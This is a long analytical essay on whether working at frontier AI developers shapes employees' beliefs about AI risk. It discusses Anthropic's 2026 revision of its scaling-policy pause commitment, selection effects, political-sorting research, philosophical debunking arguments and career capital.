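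Rotblat's reason for staying depended on whether Germany had a bomb project, which he could eventually check. An AI researcher who plans to stop once every less careful rival is gone may never reach that point.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Rotblat's colleagues apparently never wrote down what would make them stop, but Anthropic did in the responsible scaling policy it published in September 2023. The company promised to pause training or delay release if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The revision is a useful test of staff commitments because some employees had told others, and perhaps themselves, that the policy would make the company stop.

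The promise always had exceptions. Williams and Freund note that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections. Under the third, Anthropic starts with lower requirements and adopts stronger ones if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on its models' risks and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

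Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

- Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
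- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, for example, is not currently possible.

Anthropic also used the race argument, saying that if it stopped while others continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, added that a threat to pause gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. The company had the same problem as Nadia, since the more someone stands to lose when a condition is met, the more tempting it is to decide that it hasn't been met yet.

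Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people had relied on the promise, and that by endorsing the race argument Anthropic makes others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But he also thought the policy had been unworkable and that abandoning it was right. Williams and Freund were fairly negative at first but became more positive, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely and preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic wouldn't follow.

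Several employees responded publicly, and thezvi collects their statements. In 2023, Evan Hubinger had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that anyone who doubted this couldn't have read the policy. After the revision, he said he had meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move. Sam Bowman said the company had misjudged how favourable the environment would be, and called this sad.

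Drake Thomas admitted the most fault. He felt "something like mourning or grief" for the original policy, although he thought the new one was better. He accepted that many employees had made the commitments sound far more solid than they turned out to be, and he included himself among those who had acted poorly. He regretted any part he had played in recruiting people with such claims.

Another employee had published a list of things that would make them quit, including a severe or wilful violation of the policy. On the same forum, a defender of the company argued that the revision didn't count as a violation, because updating a policy and violating it are completely different actions. That is correct as a matter of wording, but anyone who had cared about the pause and used the policy as shorthand for it would have lost the pause without their condition for leaving being met.

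Employees who accepted the revision because the tests had proved ambiguous can justify their change of mind better than those who accepted it because of competition. The ambiguity was new information, which Anthropic discovered by trying to apply its own thresholds. But according to Ruben Bloom, another critic, people had predicted years earlier that competition would wear away the company's commitments. Thomas could be in the first group, since he criticised the old policy for setting precise thresholds years in advance.

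The timing makes the answer harder to interpret. According to Thomas, staff could see early discussion of something like the new policy starting in January 2025, so they had over a year to think it through, or to get used to it. Anthropic also dropped the promise before having to keep it, and no employee had to choose between a pause and a release. The employees who were most upset may have said nothing in public.

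Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm. Employees who had relied on the policy to determine when to object now have to decide for themselves.

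## Whether the job changes people or attracts those who already agree

Many of the employees who accepted Anthropic's revised policy might have accepted it on the day they joined. The same doubt applies to any difference between staff and outsiders. Suppose a survey found that employees of a frontier developer put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% on average, while similar researchers elsewhere put it at 20%. The job may have made the employees less worried, but it may also be that the most worried people never apply, are turned down, or join and then quit. These are selection effects, and they can produce a gap even if the job has never changed anyone's mind.

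The best evidence on how much of such a gap the job itself causes is about American party politics. The evidence from AI companies consists of interviews, letters and public statements.

### How departures alone shift an average

A hypothetical company hires 100 people on the same day. Half of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 30% and the other half at 10%, and none of them ever changes their mind. Each year 30% of the worried half quit, but only 10% of the others do.

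| Years since joining | Worried staff left | Less worried staff left | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 20% |
| 1 | 35 | 45 | 18.8% |
| 3 | 17 | 36 | 16.4% |
| 5 | 8 | 30 | 14.4% |

A survey that compared this group with new recruits would find less worry among longer-serving employees, the same pattern it would find if the job corrupted people. Even if the company replaces everyone who leaves, and half of its recruits are always worried, it eventually has 25 worried employees and 75 less worried ones, with an average of 15%.

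Some evidence suggests that people who don't fit in leave. *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market* (Chinoy and Koenen, 2024) cites studies in which investment professionals and doctors were more likely to leave a workplace whose politics didn't match their own. Jacob Coxon, who rejected the race argument, resigned from an AI company. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they probably lowered the average level of worry about AI there and made it high at Anthropic from the start. So Coxon could be right that Anthropic's staff understand the danger better than OpenAI's, even if neither company has changed anyone.

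Selection can also hide a real change. If recruits arrive with a risk estimate of 30% and the job lowers it to 20%, a comparison with outsiders at 20% will show no gap, even though the employees' estimate fell by a third.

### How companies choose people

Employers sometimes select for opinions, even in businesses that have nothing to do with politics. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Politics at Work*, which summarises research on Brazil, business owners who switched parties became much more likely to hire members of their new party and much less likely to hire members of their old one. When the researchers asked owners to rate invented résumés, they preferred candidates from their own party.

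Anthropic directly asks candidates about their attitudes. According to Axios, every candidate has a culture interview with an employee. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers have suggested questions but no full script, which could explain the difference.

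Two former employees said that this question wasn't always part of the interview, and candidates mentioned it in anonymous posts in 2025. One wrote that they had said they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

How well the question works depends on how many candidates guess what the interviewer wants to hear. Suppose 60 of 100 candidates would accept the loss, and all of them say so. If half of the other 40 say the same, 60 of the 80 who pass are sincere, or 75%. If 36 of the other 40 say it, the share falls to 62.5%, barely above the 60% expected without asking the question. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews, so the second case is plausible.

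The question may also select for trust in the company. Someone who thinks Anthropic would never put safety ahead of its ambitions is less likely to apply, and may find it hard to answer the question sincerely. Anthropic's staff would then trust its leaders more than outsiders do from their first day, before colleagues or owning shares had influenced them.

### The argument between Elmore and West

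Holly Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told effective altruists at frontier developers to quit. In 2016 she had thought putting safety-minded people into OpenAI was a good idea on balance. By 2025 she thought one newcomer could no longer affect the culture of a company that had a thousand employees, owed duties to its investors and was racing rivals, and she wrote that "the influence goes entirely the other way".

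Her argument explains why a newcomer would have little effect on the company, but not how much the company would affect the newcomer, and she acknowledged that she hadn't set out all her evidence. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the idea of inevitable corruption didn't match his impression of people in these jobs. Another commenter, Jason, had no opinion on whether people should join, but suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, a belief that can't be true of everyone.

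Elmore also thinks that some effective altruists who have not joined an AI company keep quiet about the danger because they hope one will hire them, or because they trust friends who work at one. If so, the companies affect people before their first day, and a study that started on that day would count the effect as selection.

abrahamrowe's *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026) describes something similar from the inside. Its author was leaving his job to start a charity, which he and others thought would do the most good, but he still felt drawn to better-paid jobs that would bring him closer to power. When he imagined those jobs at his current salary, or without the power, they lost all their appeal.

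In the comments, NickLaing said that people seem surprised when someone moves from AI safety to capabilities work. Ben West replied that he didn't know many examples of people whom AI companies had corrupted, and that the usual examples seemed unconvincing. He thought the founders of Mechanize, an AI start-up, simply had unusual moral and factual beliefs that led them to the opposite conclusion from most effective altruists.

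Someone else suggested Anthropic's pretraining staff, some of whom had trained as safety researchers. West knew only a handful of people like that, and they seemed to him predisposed to find such work acceptable. He mentioned someone whose main lesson from a safety fellowship was that they didn't fit in, because they didn't worry about existential risk the way the others did.

A commenter, calebp, answered that if clever people in this community did become corrupted, they would come across as thoughtful people with reasons that are hard to dismiss quickly. He thought West's standard of evidence might miss corruption even where it was common, but he didn't claim that any had occurred. West didn't disagree, but thought this was "privileging the hypothesis", or giving one explanation special attention before any evidence had singled it out. People who regretted capabilities work had most often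 explained to him that they had known they disagreed with the company's leaders, but had thought leaving would be even worse.

calebp is right that a thoughtful manner is no evidence of innocence. But it is no evidence of guilt either, so Elmore can't count these people as examples any more than West can count them as counterexamples. The two explanations can also both be true of the same person, who might join with a slight leaning towards capabilities work and stay because everyone around her shares it.

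West's evidence has two weaknesses. He mostly learned about people's predispositions after they had joined, and someone who has grown comfortable with pretraining may sincerely remember never having worried about it. People's regrets also can't be used to estimate how often the job changes beliefs, because anyone whose beliefs had changed permanently would have nothing to regret. Settling the argument would require records of people's beliefs from before they joined, and such records exist in politics.

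### Donations that follow the employer's

In *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions*, Stuckatz (2021) linked donations that employees of 12,737 American public companies made between 2003 and 2018 to donations from the companies' political action committees, the funds through which companies support candidates. He found that 16.7% of employees' donations went to candidates their employer's committee also supported.

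That figure could be due entirely to selection. An oil engineer might support the same senator as her company for her own reasons, and would have done so if she had worked elsewhere. Stuckatz therefore compared donations from the same company's employees to the same politician over time. If employees give a senator more in the years when their company supports her, a permanent similarity between them and the senator can't explain the difference. He found that both executives and ordinary employees gave more to politicians when the company supported them. When a committee suddenly changed how it split its money between the parties, the split in employees' donations changed modestly too.

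This is much better evidence of influence than a comparison between one company's staff and everyone else, because it compares each company with itself over time. But the analysis follows companies rather than individual employees, so some of the change could come from new staff with different politics. That is less likely when the change is sudden.

The donations may not reflect beliefs, either. Employees' donations matched their company's most closely when the recipients were powerful, moderate politicians who were valuable to the employer, and Stuckatz concluded that the motive looked more like investment than ideology. Similarly, an employee at an AI company might support its position on regulation because that position benefits the company, without changing her opinion of how dangerous AI is.

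### Following people from one employer to another

Chinoy and Koenen followed 34.5 million Americans by matching their LinkedIn profiles to voter records. They found that a Democrat's or Republican's co-worker is 10% more likely to share their party than expected from the local population. They then asked how much of this similarity arises because people adopt their colleagues' politics.

To find out, they used about 1.1 million people who had changed jobs exactly once. Suppose that two people both move from company A to company B, one in 2015 and the other in 2017, and that the researchers check their party registration in 2016. The later mover hasn't started at B yet, so any resemblance between her and B's staff must come from selection. The earlier mover's resemblance includes the same selection plus whatever B has done to her. Subtracting one from the other leaves the effect of the job:

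(effect of the job + selection) − selection = effect of the job.

This works only if selection is equally strong for early and late movers and B doesn't affect people before they arrive. Elmore's point about people who hope to be hired is a reason to doubt the second assumption at AI companies.

The job accounted for about 20% of the overall relationship between workers' politics and the politics of their workplaces, and selection accounted for 80%. Half of the workers who changed workplaces had started out as neither Democrats nor Republicans. For them, moving from a workplace with no Republicans to one where everybody was a Republican raised the chance of registering as a Republican by 5 percentage points, and the result for Democrats was the same. Few moves are that extreme, and a more typical difference of 24 points in a party's share of the workplace would raise the chance by only about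 1.2 points. For people who already belonged to a party, the effect was essentially zero.

If the same split applied to the imaginary survey of AI staff, the job would account for one point of the five-point gap. There are good reasons to think that it might account for more:

- Many employees don't know which party their colleagues support, but staff at an AI company can hardly avoid discussing AI.
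- People seldom update their party registration. A Democrat could change her mind about taxes and immigration without ever registering as something else, just as an employee could go on calling herself worried about AI after the worry had stopped affecting what she does.
- The earlier movers had spent only one to three years in their new jobs.

The difference between committed and uncommitted people may apply to AI companies better than the percentages do. The worry about these companies is mostly about recruits who arrive with firm views on the danger of AI, and they resemble the registered voters, whom the job hardly affected. An engineer who had never thought about AI risk before joining is more like the uncommitted voters. Colleagues may well shape her beliefs, but she had no earlier conviction about AI risk for them to change.

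High pay could also weaken selection by conviction in AI. In Chinoy and Koenen's survey experiments, the median Democrat or Republican would give up about 3% of their wages for a similar job that suited their politics. For an AI engineer earning $550,000, that would be $16,500 a year, and the pay gap between an AI company and many nonprofits is far larger. Some people who disapprove of a frontier developer may therefore join anyway, which would leave more employees whose beliefs conflict uncomfortably with their work and could change because of it. But someone who expects a company to help cause human extinction presumably cares about this more than the median voter cares about the wording of a job advertisement.

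### What staff say they believe

The available evidence mostly suggests that staff at AI companies worry more than comparable outsiders, and that senior staff worry more than junior ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if working at an AI company simply made people complacent.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier developers, four had left one, nine were academics and the rest worked elsewhere. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those who showed little concern were mostly academics, who were also more sceptical that AI could rapidly improve itself.

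All the company researchers said they regularly discussed such scenarios at work. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Another explained that people inside the companies had watched confident predictions about AI's limits repeatedly turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where someone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

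So universities shape opinions too, and academics are not a neutral baseline for judging company staff. Participants suggested two other explanations for the divide. Some at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, which is a selection effect. Sceptics pointed out that the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their technology will do. If the sceptics are right, working at a frontier developer might make people more worried than the evidence justifies, because believing that AI will soon transform the world makes their work seem important as well as dangerous.

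The interviews are a small snapshot, since only 25 of the 182 people the researchers invited took part. The researchers found ten of them through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. This could have made worry look more common than it is.

The July 2026 letter covers many more people but gives less information about each of them. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down later, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down now (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter. The number of signatories rose from 1,134 on 28 July to 1,324 by 2 August (Simon Willison, 2026).

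Someone who accepts the race argument could still sign this letter, since it calls for a way to slow every company at once. The personal comments are more informative than the signatures because writing one takes some thought, but the letter's website showed only 76 comments when there were 1,171 signatures. A few commenters went further than the letter, including John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, who hoped that companies would start designing ways to slow down without waiting for the government.

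Another letter is better evidence that staff will put pressure on their own employers. In 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But that letter was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and an employee could feel strongly about both without fearing extinction.

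Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is the most specific public statement from a current employee. He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning AI that is far more capable than people, and isn't clearly on track to get one. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The questions differ, but Hubinger is clearly at least as worried as researchers in general were then. He leads alignment science, a job that attracts people who are already worried.

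Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually hold more shares and have spent longer among their colleagues, so if shares or time with colleagues strongly reduced worry, Marks should have found senior staff less concerned. But this is one person's impression, and selection could explain it if Anthropic prefers to promote people who share its founders' worries about safety. Senior employees may also know more about what the models can do.

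Worry about AI can itself be a form of conformity. At a company whose chief executive warns about AI in public, an employee who thinks the risk is 1% may feel out of place. Hubinger's and Marks's statements show that staff can voice great fear and keep their jobs, but not what either man believed before he joined. An employee who now puts the risk at 15% may have put it at 5% or 40% when she arrived.

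The crude prediction that the job makes people complacent therefore fits the evidence poorly. The job may still change how people act on their fear, by making them trust their own company more or expect worse from its rivals. A survey with questions only about the chance of extinction would not detect this.

### A study that could separate the two

A better study would begin when people apply to frontier developers, before they know whether they will get the job. An independent group would ask them how likely a catastrophe is, how careful each company is, whether the race argument convinces them and what would make them quit, and would keep their answers from the employers. It would ask them the same questions again every year, including those who had turned down an offer, failed the interview or left. Because people who quit would stay in the study, their departures could no longer shift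 the average.

The study also needs a fair comparison group for employees. Rejected applicants differ from successful ones, but the study could borrow Chinoy and Koenen's approach and compare people with different start dates. Suppose that Amira and Jonas accept offers in the same month. Amira starts in January, while Jonas starts a year later because he has to finish his doctorate. If the researchers survey both in December, the company has already hired both but only Amira has worked there, so the average difference between people like Amira and people like Jonas reflects a year in the job. The comparison would fail if people delayed their start because they had doubts, and it would miss any change that began once Jonas had accepted the offer. His answers from before he applied would help to reveal such a change.

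The study might need only a few hundred people, and Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. If changes in individuals' risk estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 140 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of five points. Starting with 200 in each group would allow for nearly a third to drop out.

A change caused by the job could still be ordinary learning. To check this, the researchers could add a comparison group of outside evaluators, who test unreleased models under confidentiality agreements but own no shares in the developer and have different colleagues. If the evaluators' views changed as much as the employees' did, the most likely cause would be what both groups had seen in the models. If only the employees' views changed, their pay and surroundings would be more plausible causes. The researchers could also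 show employees their original answers and ask what had changed their minds. Ruth could cite the results she got when she tested the safety tests herself, but Tom had no such evidence to cite.

Old forum posts would allow an easier version of the study. Many effective altruists wrote about AI under their own names before they joined a company, and researchers could ask readers to rate posts from before and after the move without saying which were which. The weakness is that employees may write less freely to avoid embarrassing their employer. Anthropic could learn something with even less effort by repeating the interview question about worthless shares after four years, when staff would have millions of dollars to lose.

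## Whether a belief formed on the job should be trusted less

Suppose a good study did show that working at a frontier developer makes people think better of it. An employee who read the study would still have to decide whether to trust her own good opinion of the company less. Philosophers have discussed this kind of problem mostly with examples from religion, politics and graduate school.

### Cohen's choice of Oxford

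In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (Cohen, 2000), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen recalls choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate work in 1961. He picked Oxford because moving from Montreal to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. There he learned to sort truths into analytic ones, which are true because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, which depend on how the world is. In his second year he read a famous attack on this distinction by Willard Van Orman Quine, Harvard's leading philosopher. He worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they weren't good.

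But people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine, and Cohen couldn't believe that this was an accident. He thought that, in some sense, he accepted the distinction because he had studied at Oxford. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

Cohen thought that people have reason to doubt a belief they owe to their background when they can't honestly find any other difference between themselves and those who disagree. Someone brought up to believe that the earth is round would believe it was flat if flat-earthers had raised him, but he has less reason to doubt his belief because he can point to overwhelming evidence.

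He also considered whether he had heard a deeper case for the distinction at Oxford than he would have elsewhere. He probably had, but Harvard students had presumably heard an equally deep case against it. Similarly, an Anthropic employee may have heard the race argument from people who have refined it for years, while her friend at a group that campaigns for a pause has heard equally refined replies.

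### The argument applied to a job

For an employee who has come to believe that her company does more good than harm, the argument goes like this:

1. She believes it because of the job.
2. The job would have led her to believe it whether or not it was true.
3. So she should be less confident that it is true.

Many employees can reject the first step because they already held the belief when they applied. Others formed it at work but have since examined it carefully. Boot's *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a reply to Cohen's work of the same title, distinguishes the original cause of a belief from the reasons that now sustain it. Cohen learned the analytic/synthetic distinction at Oxford, but he still accepted it after studying Quine's objections. He could have changed his mind, as David Hume did when he gave up his childhood Presbyterianism.

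That is some comfort to an employee who has carefully considered the opposing view. But the job may also have affected which arguments she finds convincing. Boot accepts that upbringing partly shapes how people reflect on their beliefs, and thinks it irrational to hold such beliefs without any doubt.

Most of the disagreement about AI companies is over the second step. A belief can have a cause that is also good evidence for it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of someone who believes a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. An employee might likewise trust her company because she watched it delay a profitable release for a month to fix a safety problem. The job caused her belief, but only by showing her something she probably wouldn't have seen at a careless company.

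### When the origin of a belief is a reason for doubt

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have rejected the final step even if the other two were true. In his view, what matters is whether a person has good reasons for her belief. If she does, she can count herself lucky that her background led her to them.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that this would let people ignore even the strongest evidence that their thinking has gone wrong. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine.

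Vavova's main example is an imaginary experiment. A participant watches a short video and then reads data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. She finds the data overwhelmingly favorable and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email her that half the participants saw a video with hidden images, which made them read the data in a particular way. They won't tell her which video she saw.

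She can't reasonably reply that, since pet therapy works and she believes it works, she must have seen the harmless video. That reply relies on the belief that the email called into question. The experimenter could also have watched a harmful video without knowing it, but nothing suggests this, so the experimenter has no need to worry.

Vavova concludes that people should lower their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't depend on the belief or the arguments for it. "Mistaken" includes being unreliable or overconfident as well as being wrong. A stricter rule would make people lower their confidence unless they had independent reason to think they were *not* mistaken. White objects that this stricter rule leads to doubt about almost everything, since nobody can check all of their reasoning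 without relying on some of it. Vavova agrees, but points out that her own rule requires much less.

The experiments on debaters and on agents who valued a company give employees an independent reason of this kind. In these experiments, taking a side changed what people sincerely believed, and an employee can accept that result without first deciding whether her company does good. Her position is therefore closer to that of the participant who received the email than to the experimenter's. But the participant knew there was a 50% chance she had seen the bad video, whereas the employee doesn't know how strongly her job has affected her.

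White and Vavova disagree about why such discoveries are worrying. White thinks they matter only because they show that other thoughtful people disagree, or would if they existed. Vavova answers that a bias everybody shares is still a bias. If a dictator brainwashed a whole population, their beliefs wouldn't be more trustworthy because nobody dissented. Vavova's view seems to fit AI companies better, because so many well-informed people work in the industry that an employee may find few who disagree with her. Even without knowing how many people agree with her, she can know that her shares give her a motive to think well of the company.

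Vavova's rule has a gap, though. The more completely a job has reshaped someone's outlook, the less the rule requires her to question it. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have nothing left to judge with, so the rule doesn't require him to change his mind. Vavova approves of this result because it stops ordinary self-doubt from turning into doubt about everything. Most employees aren't in this Cohen's position, since they had opinions about companies, money and human nature before they were hired.

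### How much a change of mind should count

People can decide how much to trust a belief by treating their own reasoning as an instrument that may be faulty. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* discusses a cargo pilot who is 50% confident that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She studies her gauges and becomes confident that she does. Ground control then warns her that she has been short of oxygen, and that pilots in this condition do no better than chance at such reasoning. Many philosophers think she should go back to 50%, even if ground control is wrong and she reasoned perfectly.

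A job is unlikely to be as bad as that, so the calculation has to allow for reasoning that is only partly reliable. Let p be an employee's confidence, before she joined, that the company does more good than harm. Let a be the probability that someone like her comes to believe this at work if it is true, and b the probability that she comes to believe it if it is false. If all she knows is that she has come to believe it, her confidence should be

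pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose she starts at 50%, and that staff come to believe it 90% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it is false. Her confidence should be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56%. If the rates were 80% and 20%, it should be 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. The same method works for an employee who remains unconvinced:

| Staff who come to believe it if true | Staff who come to believe it if false | Right confidence for someone who came to believe it | Right confidence for someone who didn't |
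| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 90% | 44% | 75% |

The top row is the argument in its pure form, in which the job produces the belief equally often whether or not it is true. The employee's change of mind is then no evidence for the belief, so she should return to her original level of confidence, but no lower. Learning that a job makes people think well of a company is evidence that the company is harmful only if harmful companies are better at convincing their staff, as in the bottom row.

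If 90% of employees at a good company would come to believe it is good, and 70% at a bad company would believe the same, an employee who stays unconvinced provides stronger evidence than one who comes round. Doubters would be three times as common at the bad company, making up 30% of employees rather than 10%. This assumes that the doubters, like everyone else, started out thinking the company was equally likely to be good or bad. Someone who arrived certain that it was harmful, and still thinks so, provides much less evidence.

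For those who come round, how far they should change their view depends on the ratio of a to b. A person who joined at 50% and now feels 95% sure is treating her change of mind as if it were 19 times as likely at a good company as at a bad one. She might find that hard to believe about a stranger with the same job. But *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) points out that if she views herself as an outsider would, it seems she can't favour her own convictions over other people's without some prior reason to think herself more reliable. Many people find this hard to accept, but the employee can usefully ask how much she would change her view if a stranger told her he had come to trust the company after two years there, and then change her original view by about that much.

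Ruth usually knows more than the fact that she changed her mind. She can remember how many of her planted faults the safety tests caught. She can't give that result full weight and then count her change of mind as further evidence, because the result changed her mind. But the result is equally good evidence whether or not she owns shares, and anyone could check it.

The pilot's case has a similar complication. Before take-off, she would have said that the state of her brain did not affect how much fuel a given set of gauge readings indicated. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that this makes her retreat to 50% hard to fit into standard probability theory. For employees, it is reasonable to give the evidence full weight and discount the steps that relied on their own judgement. For Ruth, one such step was deciding that the planted faults resembled real ones.

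### What outsiders would believe anyway

Circumstances also shape the beliefs of people who have never worked at an AI company. The employee's friend at the campaign group may depend on colleagues and donors who think AI companies are reckless, and she might have come to agree with them even if they were wrong. If outsiders like her come to that view 90% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it is false, her opinion is just as weak as the employee's. So an employee who distrusts her own opinion can't fix the problem by adopting her friend's.

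Vavova concludes that Cohen, in his actual situation, should have become less confident. He had considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to study philosophy, but their graduates disagreed. Something was leading one group astray, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard's. He could have kept his confidence if, for example, Quine had been far more charismatic than A. J. Ayer, his counterpart at Oxford. Harvard's students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher than the arguments.

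An employee of an AI company has seen models and decisions that her friend in a campaign group hasn't, but she also has shares in the company, which her friend doesn't. Which of them is more reliable probably depends on the question. The employee is in a better position to say whether engineers can delay a release, because she has seen them try. She has less of an advantage on whether the company should exist, since much of the relevant evidence is public and she has a lot to lose by concluding that it shouldn't.

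### Carlsmith's refusal to rule out learning

Joe Carlsmith considered this problem before he started work at Anthropic. He acknowledged that the company might be an echo chamber and that people easily absorb the views around them. His impression was that he worried substantially more about AI escaping human control than the typical person there, so absorbing his colleagues' views would probably have made him less worried. But he wouldn't rule out in advance learning something that brought his views closer to theirs, because he didn't think he had a strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions.

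Carlsmith was right not to promise to ignore every move towards his colleagues' views. That would make sense only if the job produced beliefs regardless of whether they were true. Suppose a view is as likely to be true as false, and the job leads an employee to adopt it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If she trusted whichever view she ended up with, she would be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% if she tossed a coin. Even at rates of 90% and 70%, she would be right 60% of the time. The promise would also be one-sided, since Carlsmith could still move away from his colleagues' views but not towards them.

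But he could have mistrusted the size of a future change without ruling it out. If someone is now 50% confident in a claim and expects to reason well, the levels of confidence she might end up with, weighted by their probability, must average 50%. Suppose she has a 90% chance of coming round if the claim is true and a 70% chance if it is false. She then has an 80% chance of ending up at 56% and a 20% chance of ending up at 25%, which averages 50%. But if she has seen that friends who come round usually end up 95% sure, and expects the same of herself, the average rises to 81%, so she can already predict that her later self will be overconfident. She can plan to discount that confidence and still let what she sees at work change her mind.

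### Finding the real rates

Nobody knows these rates for any AI company. A study that followed applicants for years could show how many came to think well of their employer. It couldn't show how many would have done so if the company had been worse, because each company either does more good than harm or doesn't. To estimate both rates, researchers need questions on which some employees are known to be wrong.

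One such question is which company is the most careful. Staff at several companies may believe that their own employer is, and at most one group can be right. If 90% of staff at each of three companies believed it, then that 90% would be wrong at two or more of the companies. This argument adds numbers to Cohen's comparison of Oxford and Harvard. It wouldn't work for the belief that a company does more good than harm, since that could be true of all three companies or of none.

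A company could also test its staff directly. It might write 100 arguments for releasing an imaginary model, hide a serious flaw in half of them, and ask employees which ones they accept. Suppose employees accepted 90% of the sound arguments and 70% of the flawed ones, while outside reviewers accepted 60% and 20%. The reviewers would accept fewer arguments overall, but their acceptance would be stronger evidence that an argument was sound. Someone who was 50% confident in an argument should become 75% confident on learning that the reviewers had accepted it, but only 56% confident on learning that employees had. If some versions of the arguments named the employer and others named a rival, the company could also check whether staff were more lenient towards their own employer. People who know they are being tested may look harder for flaws than they do at work, so employees could accept more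 flawed arguments on the job than in the test.

Events also sometimes show whether employees' beliefs were true. Some Anthropic employees were sure that the company would keep its promise to pause, but it didn't. Researchers could collect many such dated statements and check which ones proved true. They would have to include reassuring beliefs that turned out to be true, which attract less attention, or employees would look less reliable than they are. They would also need to know which beliefs employees had formed after joining.

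## What the job adds to a career and what it may cost

People have to decide whether to take these jobs without knowing how much they could trust the beliefs they would form there. Many accept because of what they hope to do afterwards. Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials, savings and character that let a person do more later. The evidence on how working at a frontier developer affects it is mostly the opinions of career advisers and researchers, plus a few surveys of people who trained in AI safety.

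### Skills, contacts, credentials, savings and character

80,000 Hours thinks that, for many people, jobs at frontier AI developers offer some of the best career capital for work on AI safety. Employees see the strongest models and the pressures that drive the companies up close. They also learn how to get things done, as they would on any very good team. But one of 80,000 Hours' anonymous advisers doubted that raising money for a frontier developer or creating excitement about its models teaches much that is useful elsewhere.

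Colleagues are valuable contacts because many of them will influence how AI develops, but they are also the people most likely to change a newcomer's mind. Experience at the company impresses most employers, though governments and independent evaluators may distrust a former employee, especially one who still owns shares.

Savings make it easier to take a badly paid job later, but employees who spend more as their pay rises can lose much of that advantage. 80,000 Hours recommended in 2023 that people in any career save enough to live on for at least 6 to 12 months. Suppose an engineer takes home $300,000 a year after tax and spends $100,000. She saves a year's living costs in six months. If her spending rises to $200,000, she saves half as fast and needs twice as much, so saving a year's living costs takes two years.

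Character determines what a person does with the other parts. An employee who doubles her skills but stops caring about safety may do more harm than if she had learned nothing. Her character could also improve, for instance if careful colleagues teach her to admit mistakes. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, expects people to become more like those they work with. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he advised people to be sceptical of their ability to resist the culture around them.

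### How 80,000 Hours became more cautious

80,000 Hours first published its guide to these jobs in June 2023, after two surveys of people it considered experts. It ran a third survey before rewriting the guide in August 2024. It said that events over the intervening year had made it more concerned about working for frontier developers, and that it also wanted to explain why some people should still do so.

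| Subject | June 2023 | August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roles with high potential to reduce the danger | Many | Some |
| Capabilities roles | Many, especially junior ones, will do no harm and could help | Avoid them unless you trust the company to be a force for good |
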